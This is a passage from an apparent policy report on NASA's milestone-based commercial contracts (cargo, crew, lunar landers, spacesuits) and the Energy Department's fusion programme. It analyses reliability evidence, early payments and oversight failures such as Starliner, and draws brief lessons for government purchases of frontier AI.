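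On SpaceX's first paid delivery to the space station, in October 2012, one of Falcon 9's nine engines failed 79 seconds after launch. SpaceX had designed the rocket to survive the loss of one engine, and the Dragon capsule still reached the station. The rocket also carried a prototype communications satellite for another customer, ORBCOMM. The upper stage needed a second burn to take the satellite to the right orbit, but the remaining propellant was just below the level NASA required for the station's safety. NASA cancelled the burn, and ORBCOMM lost the satellite. NASA intended its safety rules to protect the station even at the expense of other cargo.

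On the next delivery, in March 2013, a pressure problem limited three of Dragon's four thruster pods. The rules required at least three working pods before Dragon could approach the station. SpaceX's engineers had all four working about five hours after launch, and the capsule arrived a day late. Both deliveries count as successes in the formula, but each depended on spare equipment or a rule about when to stop.

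### The two lost cargo flights

On 28 October 2014 an Antares rocket carrying a Cygnus exploded seconds after lifting off from Virginia. On 28 June 2015 a Falcon 9 carrying a Dragon broke apart a little over two minutes into its flight. Nobody was hurt, but NASA lost the supplies on both.

NASA's investigators traced the Antares explosion to the pump that supplied liquid oxygen to one of the rocket's two AJ-26 engines. They could not settle on a single root cause but identified three possibilities: a bearing design with too little margin, debris in the engine and a machining defect. The engines were built decades earlier for the Soviet Moon programme and refurbished by the American company Aerojet. According to Hackler, NASA's evaluators had listed them as a weakness in Orbital's bid for the delivery contract in 2008. They did not rate the weakness as significant, partly because of Aerojet's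 experience and because the engines had been in humidity-controlled storage.

SpaceX concluded that a steel strut in Falcon 9's upper stage had snapped at about a fifth of the load it was meant to bear, freeing a helium tank. A separate NASA review put more of the blame on SpaceX's design, because the company had used an industrial-grade part without screening it adequately or allowing the safety margin its manufacturer recommended.

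Before these losses, Antares had flown four times and Falcon 9 had flown 18 times without losing its main payload. By the formula above, those records were consistent with failure rates of up to 53% for Antares and 15% for Falcon 9, so neither loss should have surprised anyone relying on the flight record alone.

Another demonstration would probably not have exposed the problem with the struts. SpaceX reproduced the failure by pulling on thousands of struts, only a few of which broke far below their rating, and one more flight would have tested far fewer. For Antares, whether another demonstration would have helped depends on what destroyed the pump. If it was debris or bad machining, a demonstration would have revealed the problem only if it happened to use a faulty engine. If it was the bearing design, every flight carried the risk, and enough demonstrations would eventually have exposed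 it.

Flying a complete system is much more likely to reveal a fault that appears nearly every time, such as the software error that kept Boeing's Starliner crew capsule from reaching the station on its first test flight in 2019, than a rare defect in a part. Rare defects are easier to find by testing large numbers of parts on the ground.

The station's safety rules could not have prevented either loss, because both rockets failed long before their capsules came near the station. NASA had procedures for judging launch risk, but the station programme departed from them for commercial cargo. According to SpaceRef's *NASA's Response to SpaceX's June 2015 Launch Failure*, the inspector general found that NASA gave every resupply flight the lowest risk classification, whatever its cargo was worth, and relied mainly on SpaceX and Orbital to assess and reduce the launch risks. That was reasonable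 for food and clothing, but harder to defend for the 2015 flight, which carried a docking adapter that NASA needed for future crew capsules.

### More flights or more scrutiny

NASA is more demanding about the rockets that launch its scientific spacecraft. In a fact sheet on these launches, NASA (2023) describes three categories of rocket. A Category 1 rocket is high risk, with little or no flight history. A Category 2 rocket is medium risk, with a limited record of success that represents 89% demonstrated reliability. A Category 3 rocket is low risk, with a longer record that represents 95%. The current version of the policy behind these categories took effect in January 2008, and NASA lists it as valid until May 2028.

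NASA also sorts its payloads into four classes and matches them to the rockets.

| Payload class | Tolerance for risk | Example | Rockets NASA may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lowest | Europa Clipper, a probe to a moon of Jupiter | Category 3 |
| B | Low | Psyche, an asteroid probe | Category 2 or 3 |
| C | Moderate | TESS, a telescope that looks for planets | Category 2 or 3 |
| D | High | TROPICS, a group of small storm-watching satellites | Category 1 or uncertified, though NASA can choose a safer one |

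The reliability percentages look much more reassuring than the bounds in the earlier table, but they correspond to the same numbers of flights. At only 50% confidence, six flights without a failure support a reliability of 89%, and 14 support 95%. These figures are the reliability, r, at which a clean record over n flights would be as likely as not, so that r^n = 0.5. At 95% confidence, the same records support only 61% and 81%. A buyer who sees "95% demonstrated reliability" on a certificate therefore also needs to know the confidence level.

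NASA examines a rocket's flight history as well as the company's management systems, design and analysis, testing and handling of risk. A company can offer more of this other evidence in place of flights. When Falcon 9 received its Category 3 certification, the trade publication SpaceNews reported that a rocket needed between 3 and 14 successful launches to qualify, depending on how many additional audits and reviews NASA carried out. SpaceX did not say which route it had taken.

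A deep enough review could thus replace as many as 11 flights. Three successful flights alone don't rule out a failure rate as high as 63%, so nearly all the confidence in a rocket certified that way must come from the engineers' understanding of its design. Substituting review for flights can be sensible, because engineers know a lot about how pumps, tanks and bearings fail, and they can inspect a part or calculate its margins without launching it. But no formula converts a design review into a number of flights, and reviewers can be wrong about a weakness they have noticed, as NASA's evaluators apparently were about Orbital's engines.

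The military makes a similar trade. In 2011 the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, adopted a coordinated strategy for certifying new companies' rockets, according to GAO's *Launch Services New Entrant Certification Guide* (2013). The Space Force has since taken over the Air Force's part. The number of flights it requires depends on how mature the design is, what tests the company has done and how much risk the government will accept, as SpaceNews' *Blue Origin targets four-flight campaign for New Glenns path to Space Force* explains. Blue Origin planned four flights for its New Glenn rocket.

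United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, needed two flights for its Vulcan rocket, which the Space Force certified in 2025. The flights were a small part of the certification process. Space Insider's *U.S. Space Force Certifies United Launch Alliance Vulcan* reports that it covered 52 criteria and 180 verification tasks and included audits of hardware and software. The U.S. Space Force's *US Space Force certifies United Launch Alliance Vulcan for national security* says a company must show that it can design, produce and qualify a system that will deliver national security satellites successfully. Certification therefore covers the company as well as its rocket, and is much broader than the station programme's finding that a capsule could approach safely.

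The Space Force also demands more evidence for costlier payloads. *Agile Mission Assurance* (Steinmeyer, 2026), a briefing by the director of engineering at its launch-buying office, describes two "lanes". For missions that must not fail, such as navigation and missile-warning satellites, the government examines the history of individual parts and independently verifies the company's work. For missions that can tolerate more risk, it uses four tiers of lighter review and relies more on FAA licences and the company's own practices. The second lane is the one open to new companies, which can build a record on cheaper payloads.

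The government learned the value of scrutiny from expensive failures. Steinmeyer lists seven failed American launches between 1997 and 1999, a period in which the country lost four national security payloads worth $3 billion. A review in 1999 recommended a return to rigorous checks and a single official accountable for certifying that a rocket was fit to fly. Steinmeyer counts 113 launches in the programme's record of success. Even if all 113 had been successful flights of one unchanging rocket, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 2.6%.

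A certificate matters most when the buyer is willing to wait for it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Clears ULA’s New Rocket to Compete with SpaceX* reports that ULA had been assigned more than a dozen missions, including new GPS satellites and classified payloads, that could not fly until the Space Force certified Vulcan. The Space Force moved one of the launches to SpaceX in the meantime. Having a second supplier made it easier to wait for complete evidence before flying these missions on Vulcan.

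## The resupply contracts were signed before the demonstrations

NASA originally planned to buy deliveries only after a company had proved its spacecraft. Its 2006 statement on the choice of COTS companies described a possible later purchase "if a capability is successfully demonstrated". The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology quoted that statement in *NASA's Commercial Cargo Providers* (2011) when it complained that NASA had not followed this plan. By then NASA had paid SpaceX and Orbital more than $466 million towards deliveries, and neither company had reached the station.

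NASA awarded the delivery contracts on 23 December 2008. Its Office of Inspector General later found that they did not make the work depend on a successful demonstration.

### Why NASA did not wait

NASA signed the contracts first mainly because spacecraft take a long time to build. Lueders (2013), in *Oral History Transcript*, recalls that in March 2007 she and other NASA managers compared the companies' schedules with normal production times. If NASA signed only after a demonstration, it would wait another 27 to 30 months for its first delivery. To have deliveries by the end of 2010, when it expected to retire the Shuttle, it had to sign by December 2008.

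Bill Gerstenmaier gave reporters the same explanation on the day of the award. *NASA calls upon commercial firms to serve space station* (Harwood, 2008) quotes him as saying that NASA didn't have much choice and had picked companies it thought had a good chance of succeeding. Space.com's *NASA Taps SpaceX, Orbital Sciences to Haul Cargo to Space Station* (2008) reported that he also said NASA had no backup "per se". NASA expected the two companies to carry between 40% and 70% of its station cargo each year.

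NASA also wanted the contracts to be large. It had asked companies in late 2007 whether they would be interested, and Lueders says the answers suggested that a big contract might work as a "carrot" to get a new industry started.

NASA awarded the contracts early, so it had less evidence for choosing suppliers. SpaceX had been working under COTS for 28 months and had finished its main design reviews, but Orbital had been working for only 10 months and its design was still preliminary. Lueders says NASA could not use progress on the COTS milestones to pick the winners because it had to judge the proposals, although Gerstenmaier could consider other information about their risks.

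Signing early probably saved about two years. SpaceX made its first paid delivery in October 2012, five months after its demonstration at the station. If NASA had waited for that demonstration before signing, and delivery had taken another 27 to 30 months, the first delivery would have come between August and November 2014. This estimate assumes that SpaceX would not have built more capsules at its own risk in the meantime. Even so, SpaceX's first delivery came nearly two years after the date NASA had signed early to meet, and NASA relied on extra Shuttle flights to stock the station.

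### How the contracts released money

*ISS Commercial Resupply Services*, NASA's contract with Orbital, committed NASA to buying delivery of at least 20 tonnes of cargo and let it order up to $3.1 billion worth. SpaceX also had to carry at least 20 tonnes. NASA's initial orders were $1.9 billion from Orbital and $1.6 billion from SpaceX, so it paid up to about $95,000 a kilogram to Orbital and $80,000 to SpaceX. Only SpaceX could bring cargo back.

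NASA bought the flights through task orders, which are written orders for particular work under an existing contract. It then started each mission separately with an "authority to proceed", a written instruction to begin work on a plan it had approved for that mission. NASA could therefore have signed for eight flights but started only one or two until Orbital had demonstrated its spacecraft.

Each Orbital mission had ten payment milestones. Unlike the milestones in COTS, most of them paid for building another copy of the vehicle.

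| Milestones | What Orbital had to do | Share of the mission's price paid by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Start work, order slow-to-make parts, build part of the propulsion system and pass two reviews | No more than 50% |
| 6 and 7 | Assemble and test the capsule's service module, and receive the slow-to-make parts | 70% |
| 8 to 10 | Pass a cargo review, launch and deliver | 100%, including at least 20% for delivery |

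NASA also faced a tighter limit at the start and could pay no more than 30% of a mission's price until Orbital completed "ISS integration". To do this, Orbital had to show that Cygnus met the station's requirements, finish the equipment and software that connected the two, and agree on plans for operating them together, all of which it could do without flying.

NASA tied the payments to a launch schedule that assumed both companies would complete their demonstrations within two or three years, but they did not. *Commercial Launch Vehicles* (Chaplain, 2011), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reported that SpaceX's first delivery was due between April and June 2011, while its next demonstration had slipped to November. The contracts let NASA postpone payments when launches slipped, but the inspector general found that NASA often failed to do so promptly.

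If Orbital failed to perform before launch, NASA could terminate the contract and reclaim its production payments. But if a mission launched and failed, Orbital lost only the final payment and did not have to fly again. An Orbital mission cost NASA $237.5 million on average, so with a final payment of 20%, a failed mission would cost Orbital $47.5 million in income. NASA would have spent $190 million and lost its cargo.

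### Paying for six missions before one demonstration

Concurrency means paying for operational units while the supplier is still developing and testing the system. It saves time if the design works, but if a test reveals a serious fault, the buyer may already have paid for several units that share it.

NASA took this risk with both companies but went much further with Orbital.

| | SpaceX | Orbital |
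|---|---|---|
| Missions in production before the new rocket first flew | 3 | 6 |
| Delivery money paid before the company reached the station | About $300m | At least $633m |
| Share of the initial order | 19% | 33% |

NASA had paid Orbital $633 million by the end of September 2012, a year before Cygnus reached the station. By May 2013, Orbital had received 70% of the price of its first three missions, 50% of the fourth and 40% of the fifth. The inspector general warned that Orbital was on course to receive up to 70% of the price of six of its eight missions before its demonstration flight.

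NASA originally expected to fund three Orbital missions before the demonstration. The number grew because the demonstration slipped by at least 33 months while production continued close to the old schedule. The auditors accepted the early funding for the first three missions because NASA wanted deliveries to begin soon after the demonstration. But they questioned the roughly $150 million NASA had paid for Missions 4 and 5, which were not due to fly until fiscal year 2015.

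A vehicle of this kind normally takes 24 to 30 months to build. Orbital would not have needed to start before April 2012, even for a launch on October 1, 2014, the first day of that fiscal year. But NASA had begun paying for these missions in fiscal year 2011. Across the first six missions, Orbital started work an average of 41 months before the latest planned launch dates.

For Mission 6, NASA finally made payment depend on a flight, letting Orbital start work in December 2012 but withholding the money until the Antares rocket had flown. The auditors thought NASA should have waited for the full demonstration. The rocket's first flight carried a dummy capsule, so it could not test how Cygnus would behave near the station.

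Orbital argued that the test flight and the March 2013 completion of ISS integration had shown it could make deliveries. Yet Orbital had passed both tests before engineers found the navigation software mismatch that delayed Cygnus in September. The error was easy to correct, but NASA could discover it only after releasing the money for Mission 6.

### Capsules built too early to change

After SpaceX's Dragon splashed down at the end of its May 2012 demonstration, seawater seeped into the capsule. NASA officials explained that parts of the capsule had lost air pressure during the descent, leaving a vacuum when it hit the water. SpaceX began working on the problem but could do little to change the capsules for its first two paid deliveries, which were nearly complete.

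Water got into the capsule again in October 2012, at the end of the first paid delivery. SpaceX turned off power to several components to prevent damage, which stopped three coolant pumps and a freezer holding samples from the station. The freezer warmed by 30 degrees from its intended minus 95 degrees Celsius, but the samples survived. SpaceX could only make the storage containers more water-resistant for the second delivery, but it changed the capsule itself for the third.

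The leak did little harm, but a more serious fault would have left SpaceX and NASA to choose between flying two capsules with a known defect and delaying deliveries while SpaceX rebuilt the capsules. Under the fixed-price contract, SpaceX would have paid for the rebuilding, but the station would still have had to wait for its supplies.

Orbital had a similar problem. It ordered parts for its first two rockets before finishing the review that normally settles a design. This early production and later changes in requirements delayed a larger Cygnus, able to carry 2,700 kilograms instead of 1,700, from the third mission to the fourth.

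The delivery contracts also slowed the demonstrations they were supposed to follow. Orbital had been developing a capsule for unpressurised cargo, but its delivery contract called for a pressurised one. NASA agreed to change the demonstration to match, and Orbital's preliminary design review slipped by eight months. Chaplain reports that SpaceX delayed its second demonstration partly by adding design changes needed for later deliveries. The changes also had a benefit, since each company demonstrated a vehicle closer to the one NASA would use.

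### NASA's defence

Gerstenmaier rejected the auditors' conclusion that NASA had accepted too much financial risk with Orbital. He said the risk of not having cargo vehicles ready was much greater than the risk of losing money, and that limits on payments and other contract terms reduced the financial risk. But he accepted their recommendation to update production schedules when launches slipped.

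His first argument is strong for the early missions, and the auditors agreed with it. It is weaker for Missions 4 and 5, because NASA could have started work on them later without delaying the flights. NASA's officials also said they wanted a spare Orbital vehicle in case another supplier failed, and that hardware upgrades needed extra time. A spare would have helped if SpaceX had failed, but if Orbital's demonstration had revealed a serious design fault, the spare would probably have had it too.

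The payment limits protected NASA less than Gerstenmaier implied. Under the original contract, NASA could not pay more than 30% of any mission's price until Orbital completed ISS integration. That capped payments for all eight missions at $570 million, yet NASA had paid $633 million six months before Orbital reported completing integration. Either NASA had relaxed the limit by then or some of the payments fell outside it. NASA did enforce a later limit of 50% on payments for Missions 4 and 5, but only after the auditors had begun their work.

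Orbital said that if NASA terminated the contract because the company had failed to perform, NASA could recover all its payments. The auditors thought that might be very difficult, since a company in that position could easily have spent the money. NASA could ask for first claim on the unfinished vehicles, but these would be worth little to anyone else if their design did not work.

Orbital's other reply is stronger. The company told SpaceNews that it had spent far more on the delivery programme than NASA had paid it, and that NASA was holding back an unusually large share of the price until missions succeeded. An industry source told the publication that building vehicles at a steady rate was cheaper, and that NASA would have paid much more under the auditors' approach. That is plausible, since stopping a production line costs money, but neither Orbital nor the source gave figures to compare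 with the $150 million.

Cygnus reached the station in September 2013, so the auditors' main fear did not come true, but that does not show whether the extra payments were wise. NASA had good reason to pay early for the first few vehicles, which it needed quickly, but much less to gain from paying early for the fourth and fifth.

### The complaint in Congress

The House committee said that NASA initially promised not to spend money on deliveries until the companies had fully demonstrated their systems. It did not say who made the promise or when. But the 2006 selection statement supports the committee's account of the original plan, and Chaplain also describes COTS as two phases that NASA intended to carry out in order.

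The committee was therefore right that NASA had taken on a risk it had planned to avoid. It was less convincing on what NASA should have done instead. The committee's own paper described how the Shuttle's retirement and delays to the new spacecraft threatened to leave the station short of supplies. Keeping to the plan would have prolonged that shortage, unless NASA had found another carrier or kept flying the Shuttle.

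The committee objected more strongly to what happened after the award. According to the committee, NASA had described the two companies as "too important to fail", and NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, had repeatedly told Congress that the agency would do "whatever it takes" to make them succeed. Such assurances give a supplier less reason to fear losing its contract.

### Committing early and still being able to refuse

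A supplier most needs an anchor contract before it has proved its product, because that is when raising money is hardest. But signing that early makes the buyer's later threats to cancel less believable. Once the buyer has spent hundreds of millions of dollars and let other options lapse, cancelling would hurt the buyer almost as much as the supplier. If the buyer waits for proof before signing, the supplier may run out of money before producing any.

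According to Chaplain, NASA accepted the risks of COTS partly because it expected to have other vehicles, but as those options disappeared, it became less willing to let the companies struggle and added money to help them. By 2013, NASA officials had told the inspector general that they continued paying Orbital partly to keep a second company financially "healthy". NASA was now also using payments meant to reward progress to support a supplier it could not easily replace.

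NASA was also reluctant to use milder powers. After an Antares rocket exploded in October 2014, the inspector general reviewed the contract again. *NASA's Response to Orbital's October 2014 Launch Failure* (2015) said NASA could have saved up to $84 million by using terms it already had, NDTV reported. In one case, it could have saved $21 million because of launch delays but accepted concessions worth about $2 million. SpaceNews reported that NASA had also passed up a chance to renegotiate the price of Orbital's first two delivery missions after they were delayed.

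NASA still had two checks, and neither depended on how many future missions it had already funded. First, it withheld at least 20% of the price of each Orbital mission until the cargo arrived, however much it had already paid for production. Second, it controlled which vehicles could approach the station. Under Orbital's contract, NASA could assess the vehicle before launch and delay the delivery, or make Orbital remove the cargo at Orbital's expense. Even after launch, NASA could refuse to let the capsule approach.

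These gates covered only part of the risk. NASA took no part in the final countdown, so it had no comparable control at launch. Losing the last payment was also a modest penalty for a company that had already received 80% of a mission's price.

NASA's checks on each approach to the station held largely because refusing an approach usually meant only waiting, as NASA did for a day when Dragon's thrusters failed in March 2013. Cancelling Orbital's contract would have cost NASA its second American supplier, perhaps for years. A government that commits early to an AI developer could likewise keep the right to refuse each new use of a model, which would be much easier to exercise than a threat to cancel the whole contract. That would work only if the agency could manage without the model while it waited, as the station's crew could live on stored supplies.

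## What happened when the model was used again

NASA later bought crew flights, lunar deliveries and spacesuits much as it had bought station cargo, and the Energy Department used NASA's milestone payments as a model for funding fusion power. All these programmes had fixed payments, more than one supplier, and companies that owned what they built. Their results have been much more uneven than those of COTS.

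NASA also changed the legal arrangement, using ordinary fixed-price contracts for much of the development as well as for the finished service. In *Perfecting Public-Private Partnerships*, a study for the space industry's trade association, Kim and Mangiuca (2026) argue that such contracts suit work with clear and stable requirements. They see more promise in other transaction agreements for development, because the two sides can revise the work as they learn.

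### Commercial crew

In 2014 NASA hired Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion to carry astronauts to the space station. Each contract paid at fixed milestones and covered the rest of the spacecraft's development, its test flights and up to six regular missions. Both companies agreed to be ready by 2017.

NASA set a stricter condition for crew flights than it had for cargo. It would not begin regular flights until it had certified a company's whole system, rocket and capsule, as safe enough to carry astronauts. Before certification, each company had to fly to the station without a crew and then with one.

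SpaceX passed certification in 2020 and Boeing still has not, according to *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, the NASA inspector general's summary of a June 2026 audit.

| | SpaceX's Crew Dragon | Boeing's Starliner |
|---|---|---|
| Contract in 2014 | $2.6bn | $4.2bn |
| First uncrewed flight | March 2019, reached the station | December 2019, did not reach it |
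| Repeat of that flight | Not needed | May 2022, reached the station |
| First crewed flight | May 2020, crew returned in it | June 2024, returned empty |
| Certification | November 2020 | None as of late 2026 |

SpaceX had more trouble than the table suggests. Six weeks after its first Crew Dragon returned from the station, the same capsule exploded on a test stand as SpaceX prepared to fire the emergency escape engines. A leaking valve had let propellant into the wrong pipes. The demonstration flight could not have revealed the fault, because a capsule fires those engines only in an emergency. SpaceX replaced the valves and tested the escape system in flight before it launched any astronauts.

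NASA and Boeing together investigated the three main faults in Boeing's 2019 flight: two software coding errors and an unexpected loss of contact with the ground. One of the coding errors set the capsule's clock wrongly, and the capsule burned the propellant it needed to reach the station. Boeing repeated the flight at its own expense.

The model worked as intended for the software errors, but not for the thrusters. The demonstration exposed the software errors with nobody aboard, and the fixed price made Boeing pay for the second attempt.

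### The thruster problem

Starliner steers with small thrusters in housings that can overheat. Ground tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the heat might exceed the thrusters' qualified limits, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*, an account of NASA's later investigation. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the inquiries after those flights often stopped short of finding the direct cause, applied a fix, or accepted the fault as an unexplained anomaly. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem.

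Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on Starliner in June 2024. As the capsule approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Helium was also leaking from seven of the eight manifolds in the service module, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). Wilmore flew the capsule by hand until four of the thrusters recovered, and it then docked.

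Dragon and Cygnus could back away or wait when they had trouble on their cargo demonstrations, but Starliner had no such safe choice. The investigators concluded that backing away for another attempt, or returning straight to Earth, could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew in more danger.

NASA kept the astronauts on the station and brought Starliner home empty. On the way down another thruster failed, in the crew module, leaving only one that could do its job. If that one had failed too, anyone aboard would have died. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX Dragon in March 2025, after a trip planned to last about ten days.

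### Why the evidence did not stop the flight

NASA published the investigation in February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators named three root causes. NASA had taken a hands-off approach early in the programme and so knew too little about the spacecraft. Boeing's weak systems engineering had let the thrusters operate outside their qualified limits. And NASA's crew programme had wanted two successful companies so much that it accepted more risk.

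Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. A gate provides little protection when the reviewer has to show that a system is unsafe, because missing evidence then counts in favour of going ahead.

Optimistic schedules added to the pressure. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date. According to NASA OIG, the agency had been overconfident in Boeing because the company had long experience and used parts that had flown before. NASA had a limited contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator training data but did not exercise it, so it never fully analysed the failures in that data.

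The investigation is limited as evidence because NASA blacked out many of the technical details and Isaacman was criticising decisions made under a previous administrator. But the inspector general's auditors also found weak oversight and unrealistic schedules.

The certification gate has held, since NASA has not used Starliner for a regular crew mission. The gate before the crewed test was weaker, because managers could accept a known fault. A buyer that stages its tests has to decide what evidence it needs before each one, especially if it could hurt somebody.

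### Who paid for Starliner's delays

Boeing has paid for most of the overrun. In *NASA's IG*, a blog post hostile to the programme, Zimmerman puts Boeing's loss at more than $2 billion.

NASA has also borne extra costs, despite the fixed price. NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy Through NASA’s Commercial Crew and Cargo Transportation* reports that auditors in 2019 questioned $187 million in payments meant to speed Boeing up. In 2026 they questioned another $127.9 million, because NASA had authorised Starliner flights that might never take place. They had raised concerns about the same concurrency in the cargo contracts. NASA also paid $17 million to bring forward SpaceX flights in place of Starliner's. Before Dragon was ready, NASA bought seats on Russia's Soyuz for as much as $90 million each.

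The auditors recommended that NASA withhold payments to Boeing until NASA certified Starliner, but only payments for milestones on Starliner-3, the second planned crewed mission. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reports that NASA agreed.

In November 2025, NASA cut Boeing's guaranteed missions from six to four and limited the first to cargo. In May 2026, it said it would add six missions to SpaceX's contract. On 28 September 2026, it announced that it would use its options for Boeing's fifth and sixth flights. Upgrading Starliner and certifying a new rocket for it will cost NASA another $359 million, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026). That is about 9% of the original contract.

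NASA had a practical reason to spend the money, because SpaceX plans to retire Dragon within a few years and its Starship is too big to dock with the station. But Starliner will not carry astronauts until 2028, and NASA expects to abandon the station by 2031. The investigators blamed NASA's wish to keep a second company for the risks it took in 2024.

The cargo flight is due in January 2027, according to *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026). It will test Boeing's changes to keep the thrusters cooler. The redesigned thruster valves and the new crew module thrusters will come later (Xinhua, *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner*, 2026). Under this plan, these parts will first fly with astronauts aboard, so NASA will have to rely on ground tests to show that they work.

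### Deliveries to the Moon

NASA's Commercial Lunar Payload Services (CLPS) programme buys space for scientific instruments on private robotic landers. A pool of companies competes for fixed-price orders, and the winner arranges the launch and landing. NASA does not ask for a demonstration first, so a company's first paid delivery is also its first test. The companies launched four missions between January 2024 and March 2025, and NASA paid roughly $60 million to $120 million for each.

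| Launch | Company and lander | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Astrobotic, Peregrine | Leaked propellant and never attempted a landing |
| February 2024 | Intuitive Machines, Odysseus | Landed and tipped over, but returned data |
| January 2025 | Firefly Aerospace, Blue Ghost | Landed upright and completed its mission |
| February 2025 | Intuitive Machines, Athena | Landed on its side and soon lost power |

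One clean success in four missions would be unacceptable for carrying people or essential supplies. It is easier to defend here because NASA chose to accept more risk in return for cheap missions and spread its instruments across several companies.

NASA did not stick to that choice. Drawing on an inspector general's audit, Kim and Mangiuca say NASA based its schedules on the companies' optimistic early estimates. When problems appeared, it added reviews that were not in the original orders, which raised costs.

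The trouble was worst with VIPER, a rover meant to look for ice on the Moon. NASA ordered its delivery more than a year before the rover passed its critical design review. By then its mass had changed, so NASA had to change the delivery order and pay more. VIPER was also a poor fit for a programme designed to tolerate failure, because NASA was not willing to lose it. Ex Terra's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA's Moon Lander Programs* reports that the high stakes made NASA increasingly cautious, which added cost and delay. NASA dropped the mission in July 2024 and assigned the rover to another delivery order about a year later.

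### Spacesuits

Astronauts on the station use suits designed more than 50 years ago, and water has leaked into the helmets. In 2022 NASA signed fixed-price contracts worth up to $3.1 billion with Axiom Space and Collins Aerospace. The companies would own the new suits, and NASA would rent them after a successful demonstration.

NASA asked every bidder to offer both a lunar suit and a station suit, which probably put off companies that could make only one. It received two bids, from Collins and Axiom. According to Ex Terra's *NASA OIG*, a detailed account of the 2026 audit, Collins had long experience but a record of poor management, and Axiom had never made a spacesuit. NASA gave Collins a $97 million order for the station suit without competition, partly to keep the company active.

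Collins finished its preliminary design review a year late. In June 2024, NASA and Collins agreed to remove the company's orders because it could not meet the schedule. By then NASA had paid Collins $37 million for four milestones and had received some design data but no hardware.

NASA lost less than it might have when Collins left, because it had not yet paid out most of the money for the station suit. In July 2023 it had also given each company $5 million to start on the other's type of suit, so Axiom was already working on a station suit. But in December 2023 NASA had loosened its payment rule by approving partial payments for unfinished milestones, although the contracts required full completion.

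Axiom plans to demonstrate both suits in late 2027, more than a year and a half behind schedule. NASA's original schedules allowed less than four years from contract to demonstration, but its recent spaceflight programmes had taken an average of 8.7 years. At that pace, the suits would be ready in 2031, too late for the space station.

### Fusion power

The Energy Department's Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program is the closest copy of COTS outside spaceflight. The department uses milestone payments to help private companies design fusion power plants. It chose eight companies in May 2023 and offered them a total of $46 million for the first 18 months.

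The department and the companies then took until June 2024 to sign all eight agreements. By then the companies had raised more than $350 million in private money since their selection, over seven times what the government had offered. The awards may have helped by showing investors that the department's experts took a company seriously, but fusion was attracting private money anyway.

The early milestones were mostly plant designs and plans for solving the remaining technical problems, but some were physical tests. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best funded of the eight, said in 2025 that the department had verified a test of its magnets and paid it for the result. None of these milestones was equivalent to a demonstration flight, since nobody had built a working fusion power plant when the programme began. The department also has far less influence than NASA had in COTS, since its funding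 averages less than $6 million for each company.

### What the successes had in common

SpaceX accounts for much of the success. It built one of the two original cargo capsules and the only new crew capsule that NASA has certified. Boeing had the same customer, kind of contract and sequence of tests, and more money, but after 12 years its crew capsule is still not certified. The form of contract cannot explain that difference, so COTS was a somewhat favourable test of the model. However, NASA has repeatedly managed to limit the damage when a supplier fails.

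Having two suppliers did the most to limit it. NASA could leave Starliner's crew on the station because Dragon could bring them home, and it could let Collins go because Axiom remained. But NASA also took risks to keep Boeing in the programme and gave Collins work without competition. Two suppliers can also share a weakness. Both cargo capsules now serving the station depend on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, so a fault in it could stop all American deliveries.

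A clear physical test helps a buyer see failure, but it doesn't explain why some of these programs succeeded and others failed, because Starliner and the lunar landers had tests as clear as Dragon's. Frontier AI has no equally clear test of whether a model is safe, so a government buying it would be less able to see failure than NASA was, even in the programs that failed.

Mature technology helped COTS, because engineers had been building rockets and cargo capsules for decades. By contrast, nobody had developed and produced a completely new spacesuit for NASA since the 1970s. Buyers can also misjudge how mature a technology is. NASA trusted Starliner partly because it used parts that had already flown, but parts that worked in one spacecraft can overheat in another.

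Private customers give a company a reason to keep going when a fixed price turns out to be too low. SpaceX could sell Falcon 9 launches and Dragon seats to other customers. The auditors found no commercial market for spacesuits, according to Aviation Week. AI developers are in a much better position because they already sell their models to huge numbers of private customers.

Stable requirements matter because a company that has agreed to a fixed price must pay for changes the buyer makes later. Dave Cavossa, president of the trade association that commissioned Kim and Mangiuca's study, complains in its foreword that some government buyers sign fixed-price contracts and then manage them like cost-plus ones. Several companies told the researchers that changed requirements had cost them money. The study does not name these companies, and they have an interest in lighter supervision, but its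 account of CLPS is consistent with the complaint.

NASA's investigators thought the agency had supervised Boeing too little, so Starliner is evidence for the opposite worry. The two complaints are compatible, because a buyer can address both by deciding before signing how much evidence the stakes require and paying for it in the price. When NASA added tests to COTS, it at least paid for each one, but in CLPS it accepted a high risk of failure and then changed its mind after the companies had set their prices.

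NASA OIG's *Spacesuit Development Delays Could Impact Artemis Timeline and ISS Operations* concludes that fixed-price service contracts are not well suited to developing something like a new spacesuit. An independent review board had reached a similar view in August 2023, when it was too late to change the contracts.

That conclusion is too broad if it covers all development, because COTS is one counterexample. The same auditors found in 2026 that fixed prices had controlled the cost of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building to take astronauts to the Moon. New Space Economy reports that SpaceX's contract had grown by 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1%, although SpaceX's lander would not be ready for a landing in June 2027.

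The most likely reason for the difference is how much each company wanted the product for itself. SpaceX is developing Starship for its own plans to reach the Moon and Mars, so it can justify spending more on it than NASA pays. Collins had no comparable reason to take losses on a spacesuit that only NASA was likely to rent.

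## How the US government buys frontier AI and what its contracts require

In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Like NASA in COTS, it chose several suppliers, used other transaction agreements and fixed the amounts in advance. But it was paying to adapt frontier models that the companies already sold to private customers, and it has published very little about what the companies must show before it pays them or relies on the models.

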